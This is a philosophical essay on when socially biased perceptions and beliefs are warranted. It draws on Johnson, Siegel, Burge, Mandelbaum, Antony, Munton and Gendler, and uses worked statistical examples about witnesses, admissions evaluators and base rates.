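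Suppose a witness looks at 100 men of her own race whom she has seen before and 100 whom she hasn't. She recognises 80 of the first group and wrongly thinks she recognises 10 of the second. With men of another race, the figures are 70 and 25. When she believes that she has seen a man before, she is therefore right 80 times in 90 (89 per cent) if he is of her own race and 70 times in 95 (74 per cent) if he isn't. If 89 per cent is reliable enough for entitlement but 74 per cent isn't, she is entitled to the first kind of belief and not the second, even though she isn't prejudiced against anyone. If she has read about the other-race effect, she also has a reason to doubt the second kind.

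Gabbrielle Johnson thinks the other-race effect illustrates how perceptual biases work in general. The visual system stores regularities from its past surroundings and uses them to interpret new and ambiguous input, for example by assuming that light comes from above. Such a bias serves to track statistical regularities and involves no assumption about why they hold. Johnson therefore concludes that a perceptual social bias is warranted only when those regularities hold. A bias in thinking may also include the assumption that a group's traits come from a shared hidden nature, and its warrant then depends on whether that assumption is true.

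To compare the two, Johnson imagines a bias that leads from seeing that someone is a man to attributing danger to him. Even cautious views of what vision represents, such as Burge's, allow that people can see danger. But Johnson grants that nobody has uncontroversial evidence that perception itself links men with danger, and that clear examples of perceptual social bias are hard to find, because philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what perception represents and how far thinking can influence it. The experiments on guns ran into the same difficulty.

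Johnson takes the word "warrant" from Burge but extends it to perceptions. Burge applies it to beliefs and would resist this extension. Johnson acknowledges this and thinks that the main claims can be adapted to concern the beliefs people form when they take their perceptions at face value. On this reading, if vision makes men look dangerous, a belief that a particular man is dangerous is entitled only if beliefs formed in this way are reliable in normal conditions.

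This adaptation makes the standard stricter, because a regularity can hold without making anyone's belief reliable. Suppose that in some town two men in 1,000 are dangerous, and one woman in 1,000. Men there are twice as likely to be dangerous, so a visual system that registered this would be tracking a regularity. But if every man looked dangerous, people who believed what they saw would be wrong about 998 men in 1,000. They would be entitled to such beliefs only if the bias made just a few men look dangerous, and most of those men were.

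It also matters where the regularity holds. Siegel describes Whit, an eighteen-year-old who has always lived among white people in an American town. He knows no black men but has absorbed the attitude that they are dangerous. If he has learned to see danger in black men, he has probably learned it from films and news reports. A regularity may well hold in those pictures, but his beliefs have to be right about the men he meets. The philosopher Jessie Munton adds a stricter requirement, that a perceiver's expectations should carry over properly to new cases.

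Johnson's account suggests another way to find out where a bias lies. If it comes from stored statistics, seeing many counterexamples should gradually weaken it. Training has shifted adults' assumption that light comes from above and has reduced the other-race effect. A bias that rests on a belief about the nature of a group should weaken less, because people can treat counterexamples as exceptions. Freeman's team plans to test this kind of training by repeatedly pairing black men with everyday tools.

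### When fear makes a neutral face look angry

Siegel asks what to believe if the bias really does change how things look. Jill is worried that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, his expression is neutral, but her fear makes him look angry to her without her knowing it. Does the way he looks to her give her a reason to believe that he is angry?

If Jill had simply concluded from her fear that he was angry, most people would call that fearful thinking and wouldn't think much of her belief. It seems odd that the same fear should produce a good belief merely because it first made him look angry to her. Siegel therefore explores the view that his looking angry doesn't make Jill's belief reasonable, on the ground that experiences themselves can be rational or irrational. On this view, Jill in effect inferred her experience from an unfounded suspicion, so the experience can no longer support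 her belief. Several philosophers agree that the belief isn't reasonable but explain why differently. There is also a case for calling it reasonable, since it isn't clear what else she could reasonably believe, and some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Richard Fumerton, think it is.

Burge can agree with Siegel that Jill's belief is in poor standing, but he can't explain why as she does. He holds that a perception can't be rational or irrational, and that Jill's perception was never her reason for the belief. For him, the belief's standing depends on whether the process that led from Jack's face to her belief is reliable in normal conditions. A critic could reply that the process is just seeing whether someone is angry, which most people do well, and this raises the generality problem again. But Jill's fear, unlike the lantern by the cave wall, changes how her visual system works,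 so an accurate description of the process has to include it. Seeing anger because one fears it is presumably not a reliable way to find out who is angry.

This answer doesn't cover every version of the story. If fear only makes Jill study Jack's mouth and eyebrows more closely, her vision may be working properly with better information, and she could be entitled to what she then believes.

Siegel's view and the entitlement test can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose that a good friend, who is right about such things four times in five, told Jill that Jack was angry. Her expectation is well founded, so Siegel's complaint about unfounded fear doesn't apply, even if the expectation makes him look angry. But if he would have looked angry to her whether or not he was, then seeing him adds nothing, just as seeing a wall look red added nothing once the lamps made all the walls look red.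 She had grounds to be 80 per cent sure before she saw him, and she has no grounds to be surer now. If she thinks that her eyes have confirmed what her friend said, she has counted the same evidence twice. On Burge's account, she can be entitled to her belief because of her friend's word, but not because of what she sees.

The biases that Yang and Johnson describe are harder for Siegel to criticise. If a visual system has picked up a misleading association independently of the person's beliefs or fears, no unreasonable attitude lies behind the experience. Even if the stored association can be called an expectation, it is difficult to say what would make it unreasonable, except that it leads to false beliefs. The entitlement test depends on whether the association leads to false beliefs, so it applies in the same way whether or not the person is prejudiced.

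Siegel thinks the question matters in court. American law allows police officers to use force if they reasonably perceive a threat, and courts usually decide this by asking what a reasonable person would believe if things looked to them as they did to the officer. Siegel objects that things might have looked that way only because of an unreasonable prejudice. If so, a reasonable person in the same circumstances wouldn't have had that experience, and a jury need not take it for granted. Siegel adds that nobody knows what the officers in the well-known shootings of black boys and men actually experienced.

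The entitlement test supports Siegel's conclusion about belief. If a boy looks dangerous to an officer because of an unreliable bias, the officer isn't entitled to believe that the boy is dangerous, however vivid the impression. The officer may still be blameless, so a court deciding whether to excuse him needs to know more than whether he was entitled to his belief.

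## Biased social beliefs that come from automatic thinking

In the dissertation *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, Gabbrielle Johnson imagines that Mary applies to two graduate programmes in mathematics and both reject her. Mr. T, who reads her first application, has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking. Ms. O, who reads the other, professes egalitarian principles but finds that Mary just seems less suitable. She doesn't spell out her reasons, and they wouldn't hold up under questioning. Johnson also imagines a computer program that rejects Mary because of what it has learned from past admissions. Neither Mr. T nor Ms. O misread Mary's file, so any bias came in afterwards, in their thinking.

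Mr. T's belief rests on reasons, namely that Mary is a woman and that women are worse at abstract thinking. An evaluator therefore has to examine the premise about women and the inference from it to Mary. That premise needs its own warrant, which Mr. T doesn't supply by writing books in its defence. Even if one grants him the premise, the inference is weak, because he can conclude little about one applicant from a claim about women in general. If her file also contains excellent grades, they are a defeater for his belief.

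Ms. O's belief doesn't seem to be based on a reason. Suppose that she calls one of Mary's letters of recommendation lukewarm, a colleague shows her that it is glowing, and she starts finding fault with the personal statement instead. Then her belief was never based on the letter. By the procedure for sorting warrants, her belief is at best entitled. It might be, since an experienced evaluator might recognise talent as the birdwatcher recognises a wren. Whether she is entitled to it depends on whether her way of forming such beliefs is reliable.

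It also isn't obvious that Mary's sex affected Ms. O's response to her. Johnson suggests looking at cases of mistaken identity. If Ms. O is equally unenthusiastic about a man she mistakes for a woman because of his first name, then she is responding to the sex she believes the applicant to be, not to something that merely tends to go with being that sex.

### Biases that nobody has stored

Johnson uses "bias" neutrally. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, and a bias is whatever systematically leads a mind to one of them. A social bias leads from the thought that someone belongs to a group to the thought that the person has a trait stereotypical of that group. Mr. T gets from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable" through a theory, and Ms. O through a quick association. Johnson counts both as having the same bias because it leads them from the same thought to the same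 conclusion.

Thomas Kelly, whose theory Johnson discusses, defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. This is closer to everyday use, since calling someone biased is usually a criticism. But under Kelly's definition, an evaluator cannot tell whether Ms. O is biased without first knowing whether she has broken a norm, which is what the evaluator wants to find out.

Johnson's *The Structure of Bias* (2020) argues that a bias need not be represented anywhere in the mind. Most philosophers have looked for bias among the things a person represents, such as stereotypes, an approach Johnson calls representationalism. But Ms. O might go straight from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable" without thinking, even unconsciously, that women are unsuitable. Human vision may work like this too, since it treats light as coming from above and probably stores no statement to that effect.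 In an example Johnson borrows from Daniel Dennett, a chess player may be aware of each move she makes and still be surprised when her opponent complains that she is always trying to get her queen out early.

Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. His example came from Euclid, but the kitten example works too. The Tortoise accepts that the kitten is either in the basket or under the bed, and that it isn't in the basket, but he won't conclude that it is under the bed. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if those two things are true, the kitten is under the bed. The Tortoise accepts it and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever with the same result. So anyone who reasons must at some point simply move from the premises to the conclusion, and their readiness to do so can't be another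 premise.

Johnson compares Ms. O to a logic student who learns the rule that leads from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", and realises that she has been following it all her life. The student has found a pattern in her own thinking, but this doesn't show that she ever consulted the rule. Likewise, Ms. O might review ten years of her decisions and work out that she marks women down. She would then have a belief about her bias, but this wouldn't show that the bias itself had always been a belief.

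Carroll's argument shows only that some steps in thought must work without a stored premise. It doesn't show that Ms. O's step is one of them, because "women are unsuited to mathematics" can easily be a premise, as it is for Mr. T. Johnson has therefore established only that bias could work without a stored premise, and psychologists would have to find out whether anyone's does.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a bias is a hidden belief or a rule that people follow without storing it. In one set of experiments, people could predict fairly well how they would score on the Implicit Association Test if the experimenters told them to attend to their gut reactions to the pictures. Johnson points out that a gut reaction is the result of a bias. Ms. O may notice that she feels lukewarm about Mary without noticing what made her feel that way. Later work suggests that people often can't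 tell what their biases are until they have something concrete to react to, as one would expect if they had access only to the effects of their biases. But a hidden belief would produce the same pattern as an unstored rule, since people would be unaware of either one until it had an effect.

### The case for unconscious beliefs

Mandelbaum (2014) argues in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs. On his view, someone with an implicit racial bias believes that black men are dangerous, rather than merely associating them with danger. Ms. O would then be much like Mr. T, except that she doesn't know what she believes.

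Mandelbaum reasons that if an argument can change an implicit bias, the bias isn't an association, because arguments can't change associations. Someone who thinks of pepper whenever he thinks of salt can lose the habit if he keeps coming across one without the other. If an association includes a good or bad feeling, pairing the thing with the opposite feeling can also change it.

He then presents experiments in which something like argument did change people's automatic reactions. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2005) taught participants to dislike a stranger and then told them that this stranger disliked someone else. In a test of automatic reactions, the participants liked this other person, as though they had reasoned that the enemy of their enemy was their friend. If they had only been adding up associations, two bad feelings should have made them dislike this person.

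Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2009) gave students one of two texts in favour of hiring more African American professors. One made strong arguments, for example that classes would shrink by a quarter and tuition fees wouldn't rise, while the other made weak ones, such as that the university would look trendy. Students who read the strong arguments showed more favourable attitudes to African Americans on the Implicit Association Test than those who read the weak ones, although both texts mentioned African American professors equally often.

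If Mandelbaum is right, Ms. O's belief has to meet the standard for justification. She reasons to it from an unconscious premise about women, and since 2013 Burge has allowed reasons to count even if the believer can't access them. The question is then whether the premise has any warrant. It might have some if she picked it up as a child from people she was entitled to trust, as Solomon did in his village. Otherwise it can't give her belief about Mary any warrant. Her egalitarian principles wouldn't help, because she didn't reason from them.

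Other evidence fits Mandelbaum's view less well. Johnson (2019), in *The Psychology of Bias*, describes an experiment by Aiden Gregg and colleagues (2006), who told participants good things about one imaginary tribe and bad things about another. After the participants had taken the Implicit Association Test, the experimenters said that the two descriptions had been swapped by mistake. On a second test, the participants' preference for the first tribe was much weaker but hadn't reversed. A plain association shouldn't weaken because of a single announcement, but someone who believed the announcement and reasoned from it should have come to prefer the other tribe.

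Johnson finds that each theory handles half of the evidence. The theory that implicit biases are associations easily explains why they differ from what people sincerely say, but not why arguments affect them. The theory that they are beliefs easily explains the effect of arguments, but not the difference from what people sincerely say. Defenders of association reply that reasoning sometimes spills over into associations, and Mandelbaum replies that minds contain many separate and conflicting beliefs. Both replies are possible, but Johnson objects that neither explains why the spillover or conflict happens when it does.

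Several writers deny that implicit attitudes must be either beliefs or associations. The Brains Blog's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* defends the view that they take part in inference-like steps but aren't beliefs. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, proposes that they are mental images, a kind of perceptual processing not directly triggered by anything in front of the eyes. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that if non-associative interventions work, both the received view and its recent rival are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, Alex Madva questions Mandelbaum's starting point by arguing that associations can form and change quickly.

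An evaluator can judge Ms. O's belief without settling this dispute. If the women who apply are as able as the men, her belief fails either way, because a hidden premise would be false and probably unwarranted, and an association would be unreliable. The two diagnoses lead to different verdicts only if the bias mostly produces true beliefs.

### Does the marker indicate the trait?

The philosopher Louise Antony has proposed a test for biases, which Johnson describes and then criticises. The test involves identifying the marker a person relies on and the trait they use it to detect, finding out whether the marker indicates the trait, and, if it does, asking what facts about the world make the two go together.

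Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to Ms. O's programme, and 40 of each group would do well. If every woman struck her as unsuitable, she would be right about 60 of them. She would also be right about 60 of the men if she judged all of them unsuitable. Being a woman is no evidence of unsuitability here, and her judgments about the women are mostly true only because most applicants are unsuitable. So a bias doesn't pass Antony's test just because the judgments it produces are usually true.

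Antony expects many social biases to fail in this way. She holds that a bias is epistemically in order when the marker does indicate the trait, even if the two go together only because of past injustice. The injustice is still wrong, but the remedy is to change society, after which, she says, we can "indulge our biases, without injustice".

Johnson thinks Antony's test is roughly right for biases that only track statistics, as those in perception probably do, but not for biases based on the assumption that a whole group shares a hidden nature. Psychologists call this way of thinking psychological essentialism. For example, people tend to think that tigers share a hidden nature that makes them tigers and causes their stripes and roar, so they would still call a tiger without stripes a tiger. This way of thinking works well enough for animals. Johnson argues that people think about men and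 women in the same way, although no inner nature common to all women and only women explains the traits that stereotypes ascribe to them.

Johnson illustrates the difference with the belief that women apologise often. Suppose two men both expect a new colleague to apologise a lot because she is a woman, and such expectations are usually right where they live. One tacitly assumes that women's biology makes them deferential. The other expects it because he has seen how people treat women who aren't deferential. On Antony's test, the two expectations are equally good. On Johnson's view, the expectation that depends on biology lacks warrant, because the assumptions a person relied on matter as well as the conclusion they reached.

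### What children expect of boys and girls

Some of the evidence that people essentialise gender comes from children. Marianne Taylor and colleagues (2009) told children aged five to ten about a baby girl who went to live with her uncle on an island of boys and men, or about a baby boy who went to live with his aunt among girls and women. They then asked whether the baby would later want to sew or build things, play with tea sets or toy trucks, and become a nurse or a firefighter. Johnson reports that the children regularly based their predictions on the baby's sex, though less often for behaviour than for the body.

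The island matters because it takes away the usual influences. A child who thinks that girls like tea sets because their friends have them should expect a girl among boys to like trucks. The children expected her to like tea sets, so they seem to have thought that this preference came with being a girl. A simpler explanation is that they associated girls with tea sets and ignored the island. But they were more cautious about behaviour than about bodies, which suggests that they gave some thought to upbringing.

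The children's ages also limit what we can conclude about someone like Ms. O. The five- and six-year-olds reasoned about boys and girls much as they did about species of animals, while the ten-year-olds and the adults gave upbringing a larger role. Johnson adds that similar experiments about race didn't find the same pattern in children's predictions about behaviour. Other research links essentialist thinking about race with accepting racial stereotypes. Adults may also still make an assumption automatically after learning to answer questions about it differently, but the island stories can't show that they do.

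Essentialist thinking does not require a stored belief about essences either. Johnson suggests that people may be born with a mechanism that makes them draw essentialist conclusions as soon as they classify something as a tiger or a man. They learn which categories to treat this way partly from how others talk. If so, Ms. O's bias could be essentialist without being stored.

### Whether the assumption makes it reasoning

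The third and fourth questions in the sorting procedure are hard to answer for this kind of bias. Johnson says that essentialist thinking requires something like inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a claim because it would best explain what one has observed. If Ms. O is drawing an inference, then "Mary is a woman" is her premise, and her belief is a candidate for justification after all.

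On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account in *Inferential Transitions*, a person who forms a biased social belief automatically is probably making an inference. They hold that inference is, at its core, a step from one thought to another guided by a rule built into the mind's architecture. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, and being guided by it is enough for her to appreciate it implicitly.

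The answer is less clear on Burge's account. Burge requires competence in a rule of inference, and the premises should help explain why the conclusion is worth believing. "Mary is a woman" explains why Mary would be unsuitable only to someone who assumes that women are unmathematical by nature, and that assumption is false. I think it is most natural to say that Ms. O lacks the competence, since there is no good rule here for her to be competent in. Her belief is then again a candidate for entitlement. If we say instead that she reasons by a bad rule, she still has no justification.

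The label therefore makes no difference to a bias that is both essentialist and unreliable. For a reliable bias, such as the expectation about apologies, Johnson's verdict doesn't follow from Burge's conditions and needs its own defense. Burge requires the source of a belief to be reliable in normal conditions, but he doesn't require every assumption built into it to be true. Human vision, for example, works as if the marks on a patterned surface were all roughly alike, so a patch of flattened circles looks like a slope. The pebbles on a beach are never all alike, but a person who sees that the beach slopes down to the water is entitled to believe it.

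Johnson could reply that the assumption about patterns is nearly true, whereas nothing even resembles a female essence that makes women apologise. But some completely false assumptions seem harmless too. A farmer who tells the time by the sun might always have assumed that the sun goes round the earth, yet hardly anyone would deny that she knows when it is noon. Her mistake never affects her answers, because the sun crosses the sky in the same way whichever of the two is moving.

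An essentialist assumption isn't harmless in this way. The man who thinks that biology makes women apologise will be wrong about women who grew up without the pressure to do so, and he won't see any reason to expect a difference. Perhaps the real fault in his expectation is that it is right only while circumstances stay the same. If so, Johnson's objection is about reliability after all, but over a wider range of conditions than those in which the bias formed. Burge's test doesn't cover that range, so anyone who accepts Johnson's verdict is adding a condition to the test.

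### What the bias is for

Johnson also supports the verdict by asking what a bias's function is. A bias whose function is to register which things go together succeeds if those things do go together. On this view, an essentialist bias has the function of tracking what causes a group's traits, so it fails when it gets the cause wrong, however accurate its predictions are.

This requires some way of telling what function a particular bias has, and Johnson looks to its history. But real biases usually have mixed histories. The man who expects apologies may have copied his expectation from both his father, who based it on a pattern he had noticed, and his grandfather, who based it on a theory about women. It isn't clear which of them gave the bias its function, or whether it has one.

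The history that Johnson favours also raises a difficulty. Some researchers think that people first reasoned in an essentialist way about plants and animals and later extended this reasoning to social groups, though others doubt it. If the first group is right, the normal conditions of the competence would be encounters with living species, where it is presumably quite reliable. Someone who applies it to women would then resemble the person on the sea floor, whose vision took shape under the sun and who is still entitled to believe that dents are bumps. Ms. O would therefore be entitled to her belief about Mary, even though it is wrong.

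Johnson draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, that people took a way of thinking from a domain where it was useful to one where it is unwarranted. Burge's standard supports this conclusion only if we describe the source of Ms. O's belief more narrowly, as the step from "woman" to "unsuited to mathematics" rather than as essentialist thinking in general. She can only have learned that step among other people, so its normal conditions are those of the society in which she learned it, and it was unreliable there if women were as able as men. I think this is the better description, because nobody is born treating mathematical talent as a trait of one sex. But this is the generality problem again, and this time psychologists can't solve it just by identifying the process, because the general mechanism and the learned step are both real and both help explain her belief.

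### Siegel's wider notion of inference

Susanna Siegel offers a different way to criticise Ms. O. On a common view that goes back to Frege, a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and believes it partly for that reason. According to a paper on Minds Online, others use "infer" more loosely and would say, for example, that people unconsciously infer each other's emotions from subtle facial cues. Ms. O doesn't meet Frege's condition, since she couldn't say what supports her belief and doesn't think of herself as relying on Mary's sex.

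Siegel thinks that inference doesn't require this. In one of her examples, someone waiting in line at a post office listens to the clerk dealing with a customer and comes to think that the clerk is kind. The person couldn't say which words or gestures led to this thought, or what general rule connects them with kindness. Siegel holds that the thought can still be the conclusion of an inference. If so, Ms. O could have inferred that Mary is unsuitable, and one can criticise her for inferring badly, much as one criticises Mr. T.

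This has an advantage over Burge's account, on which Ms. O's mistake is more like a defect in an instrument than like bad thinking. Many people will feel that Burge's account lets her off too lightly. She is an intelligent adult judging an application, and they will want to say that she judged it unreasonably.

However, calling her step an inference doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Her starting point, that Mary is a woman, is true and well supported. If she also has no stored belief about women, the fault can't lie in an unfounded premise, so it must lie in the way she responded to her starting point. The obvious explanation of why that response is bad is that people who respond in this way usually end up with false beliefs. Siegel's notion therefore covers these cases more naturally if a hidden belief or an essentialist assumption is in the background. Where there is only an association,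 I think the notion still needs a test of reliability like Burge's.

### Choosing a remedy

Johnson argues that a correct diagnosis also matters for correcting a bias. The table applies this to Ms. O.

| What leads Ms. O from "woman" to "unsuitable" | What to evaluate | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| An unconscious belief about women | The warrant for that belief | Evidence and argument |
| A statistical association | Its reliability where she learned it | Many counterexamples |
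| An essentialist assumption | Its reliability and, for Johnson, its truth | A better explanation of the differences she has noticed |

Meeting many female mathematicians should weaken a statistical association more than an essentialist assumption, which tends to survive counterexamples. Johnson suggests correcting essentialist assumptions by explaining group differences in terms of people's circumstances. If Ms. O has noticed that fewer women than men apply, someone could tell her that the girls' schools nearby don't teach advanced mathematics. Experiments by Nadya Vasilyeva and Tania Lombrozo suggest that people can learn to think of group traits this way. Wording may matter too, since nouns for groups seem to encourage essentialist thinking more than descriptions of what people do or prefer.

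Most people probably have several kinds of bias at once, and these can reinforce each other. Someone who thinks men are violent by nature will pay more attention to reports of violent men, and so come across more examples that seem to confirm the belief. Johnson therefore recommends working on both the examples a person comes across and their explanation of them.

Calvin Lai and colleagues (2014) held a research contest to find brief interventions that reduce the preference for white over black people, as measured by the Implicit Association Test. They tested 17 interventions on more than 17,000 people, and eight worked. Interventions that gave people examples contrary to the stereotype were among the successful ones, while asking people to take another person's perspective or to reflect on egalitarian values did little. In 2016 Lai and colleagues tested the successful interventions again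 on more than 6,000 people. The interventions reduced the preference immediately, but no effect remained after a delay of several hours to several days.

Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants in total. They found that the procedures tested could change the results of implicit tests, though often only slightly, and hardly changed behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session.

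Johnson cites these trials and says that one would expect their modest results if people have many biases that respond to different treatments. But one would also expect these results if the treatments were too short or the test measured bias poorly. The trials mostly targeted feelings and associations about race, so they provide little evidence about whether explanations work better than examples against an essentialist assumption, the most distinctive part of Johnson's proposal.

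Lai and colleagues' findings bear on the remedy for statistical biases, and they are somewhat discouraging. Suppose that Ms. O's association reflects 1,000 mathematicians she has come across, 900 of them men. After a session with 20 female mathematicians, the proportion of men falls from 90 per cent to about 88. A bias that matched this proportion would barely change in one session, but the change would last. Lai and colleagues found an immediate change that disappeared. This looks more like a difference in what people had on their minds than like learning, so it doesn't tell us what a few years with many female colleagues would do.

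All of this would come too late for Mary. It would help her more if the programme removed her name and anything else that indicates her sex before Ms. O read the file. Whatever leads Ms. O from "woman" to "unsuitable" starts with the thought that the applicant is a woman, so this works without diagnosing what that process is. It would also work on Mr. T, though it would change neither of their minds.

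Avoiding information about sex doesn't remove every source of unfairness. Johnson imagines another evaluator, Dr. R, who deliberately does this and goes only by standardised test scores. Dr. R rejects Mary because her scores are low. Johnson thinks one could still call this a form of gender bias if women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation. Elsewhere Johnson is more hesitant about a similar case, in which a reader chooses papers by how often others have cited them and so ends up ignoring women without ever noticing who wrote what. By Burge's standard, it doesn't matter much whether we call Dr. R's decision gender bias. Dr. R's belief that Mary is unsuitable rests on a reason, her score, and the belief is as good as the evidence that people with such scores do badly in the programme.

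## Stereotypes that match the statistics

The people in the remote valley learned from their elders that left-handed people steal. Suppose the elders were partly right, and the valley's left-handed people are twice as likely as its right-handed people to have stolen something, at 8 per cent against 4 per cent. The villagers' bias would then pass Antony's test, since the marker does indicate the trait.

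A shopkeeper in the valley notices that a customer is left-handed. She could now think any of three things, and they deserve different verdicts.

| What the shopkeeper thinks | How it fits the facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Left-handed people here are twice as likely to be thieves" | True | Warranted, if it came from a reliable source |
| "There is an 8 per cent chance that this customer is a thief" | Matches the figures | Warranted, until she learns something else that bears on it |
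| "This customer is a thief" | False of 92 customers in 100 | Not warranted |

The outright belief fails because inferring "thief" from "left-handed" is wrong 92 times in 100, even though the group difference is real. The figures support the belief that the customer is honest, which would be right 92 times in 100 for left-handed customers and 96 times in 100 for right-handed ones. As with the bowl of mostly red balls, these frequencies may give her warrant without knowledge. So the difference between the groups doesn't change what she should believe outright about either customer.

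Although 8 per cent is still a small chance, the raised expectation affects what she should make of other evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of thieves glance around before they put something in their bag, and so do 3 per cent of honest customers. Of 1,000 left-handed customers, 48 thieves and about 28 honest people will glance around, so a left-handed person who does this is a thief about 63 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 right-handed customers, 24 thieves and about 29 honest people will do it, which gives 45 per cent. The same glance therefore makes theft more likely than not only if the customer is left-handed. Neither figure is close to the nine in ten that seemed enough for seeing bumps, so she still shouldn't conclude that either customer is a thief.

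### When something else explains the difference

Suppose the valley's shops are reluctant to hire left-handed people, so half of left-handed people are out of work, compared with a tenth of right-handed people. Whichever hand they use, 13 per cent of people without work have stolen something, and 3 per cent of people with work have. These rates produce exactly the 8 per cent for left-handed people and 4 per cent for right-handed people. Once the shopkeeper learns that her customer has a job, the chance that he is a thief is 3 per cent, and his being left-handed does not change it. If she still thinks it is 8 per cent, she is ignoring evidence she has.

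In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is how far one can properly extend it to new cases. An interview write-up from Hear This Idea, *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, gives an example. A friend asks whether to have her Dalmatian spayed. You read that nearly all Dalmatians are infertile, and tell her not to bother. Your belief about Dalmatians is accurate, but they are infertile because people spay them, so the statistic doesn't extend to her unspayed dog.

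On Munton's view, a belief about a statistic comes with an implicit picture of the circumstances in which the statistic would hold. If that picture is wrong, the believer will misjudge new cases even when the statistic is right. The shopkeeper makes this mistake if she applies the 8 per cent to a left-handed man who has just moved from over the mountains, where shops hire everyone. She might make it by assuming that left-handed people are thieves by nature. Hear This Idea points out the opposite mistake, which is to attribute every difference to society. Old people may sprint more slowly partly because nobody expects them to sprint, but they would still be slower if everyone did.

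Burge could accept all of this and place the fault in the step from the group to the newcomer, whereas Munton finds a flaw in the belief about the group itself. If the shopkeeper never meets a newcomer, her belief may be faultless on Burge's account, but on Munton's it still contains an error, even if the error has not yet caused any harm.

### Munton on what vision learns

A visual system also learns from the cases it encounters, but it can't ask why a pattern holds, as the shopkeeper can ask why left-handed people steal more. Munton's *Perceptual Skill And Social Structure* (2019) argues that a visual experience could be racially biased simply because the visual system has accurately recorded what it has encountered. The resulting beliefs could meet both the requirement that beliefs be reliable and the requirement that they fit the evidence.

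Suppose a girl grows up in a town where the police constantly stop men of one ethnic group. She mostly sees these men during police stops, when they are angry nine times in ten. Her visual system adapts to this pattern, so when such a man's expression is hard to read, he looks angry to her. In her town she is right nine times in ten, and her belief that he is angry meets Burge's conditions. Then she moves to a city where the police leave these men alone, and a hard-to-read expression means anger only one time in ten. She is now wrong nine times in ten, but at first she keeps her entitlement, like the person who has just moved to the sea floor.

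Munton's argument implies that something was wrong before the girl left. She learned a pattern in police stops but sees it as a pattern in the men. She didn't respond badly to what she saw, and Munton thinks we will struggle to find a flaw if we look only at the individual and not also at the society around her. Munton says that unjust social structures "gerrymander" the regularities people meet, much as politicians redraw voting districts to suit themselves, and so limit how skilled a perceiver can become.

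This would tighten Burge's condition, which requires a perceptual competence to be reliable in the conditions that shaped it. Munton's standard, as Johnson quotes it, also requires the ability to "go beyond the actual sample encountered" and predict what other instances will be like. By that standard, the girl's belief lacks entitlement even in her home town.

It is hard to say which other instances count. The assumption that light comes from above fails on the sea floor, so if failing somewhere were enough to remove entitlement, people wouldn't be entitled to their beliefs about bumps either. According to iCog's *Can a visual experience be biased*, learned visual expertise is a virtue only while the perceiver's environment and goals stay stable. Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in *Bias in perceptual learning*, similarly hold that the benefits of such learning depend on the training environment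 and on the learner's narrow interests. So one could count only the cases that a perceiver is likely to meet, which would usually exclude the sea floor but include cities, since people often move to them.

This version separates the girl from people who see bumps, but it oddly makes her entitlement to believe that the man in front of her is angry depend partly on how likely she is to move house. One could instead apply the stricter standard only to patterns that injustice has produced. But a pattern with an innocent cause can be just as fragile, and it isn't clear why the cause should matter to anyone interested only in truth.

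Johnson suspects that perception can't meet Munton's standard at all, because predicting beyond one's sample takes abilities that belong to thinking. That is plausible if the visual system has to represent why a pattern holds. But if the standard required only that the pattern hold in further cases, perception could meet or fail it without representing why. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle fails Burge's ordinary test of reliability even if it can't do better.

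Munton's later chapter *Bias in a Biased System* argues that the standard epistemic criteria can't distinguish prejudiced vision from vision that is biased in the neutral sense. It proposes instead to judge visual skill relative to several goals, which may compete. On this view, the girl's vision is good enough for getting through a police stop in her town but bad for getting to know these men anywhere else. Entitlement doesn't depend on goals in this way, so one could add the proposal to Burge's test without changing the test itself.

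### Gendler's dilemma

Accurate statistics can mislead, but ignoring them can also lead to errors. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler 2011) begins with an example. During the Vietnam War, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the pilot identifies it as Cambodian. Tests show that he identifies such planes correctly 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15 per cent are Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, he would identify 29 as Cambodian, and only 12 of those would be Cambodian, so the chance that the plane was Cambodian is 41 per cent. Most people put it well above half, because they go by the pilot's record and neglect the base rate, which is how common each kind of plane is.

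Gendler then discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were black men. Gendler remarks that whatever mistake the woman made, it doesn't seem to have been neglect of the base rate.

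The woman who took Franklin for an attendant made a different mistake. Suppose that the building had 28 black attendants and two black members. If she had known only that Franklin was black, she could have been 93 per cent sure that he was an attendant. But the attendants wore uniforms, and he wore a suit. Even if one attendant in 100 had been out of uniform, the chance that he was an attendant would have dropped to about 12 per cent. Gendler allows that the base rate may have been high enough to make her assumption rational despite the suit, but on these figures it was far too low. By Burge's standard, the suit was a defeater that she could see.

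Gendler thinks that people who reject their society's racial stereotypes face a dilemma. Either they fail to take in real information about how jobs and other traits are distributed, and so neglect base rates, or they take it in and must then use mental effort to control the associations it sets off. If they don't, they risk treating people as the woman treated Franklin. Gendler describes three harmful effects of having such associations. The first is the other-race effect. The second is stereotype threat, in which people can do badly on a test when something reminds them of a stereotype about their group's ability. The third is that people think less well after talking to someone of another race.

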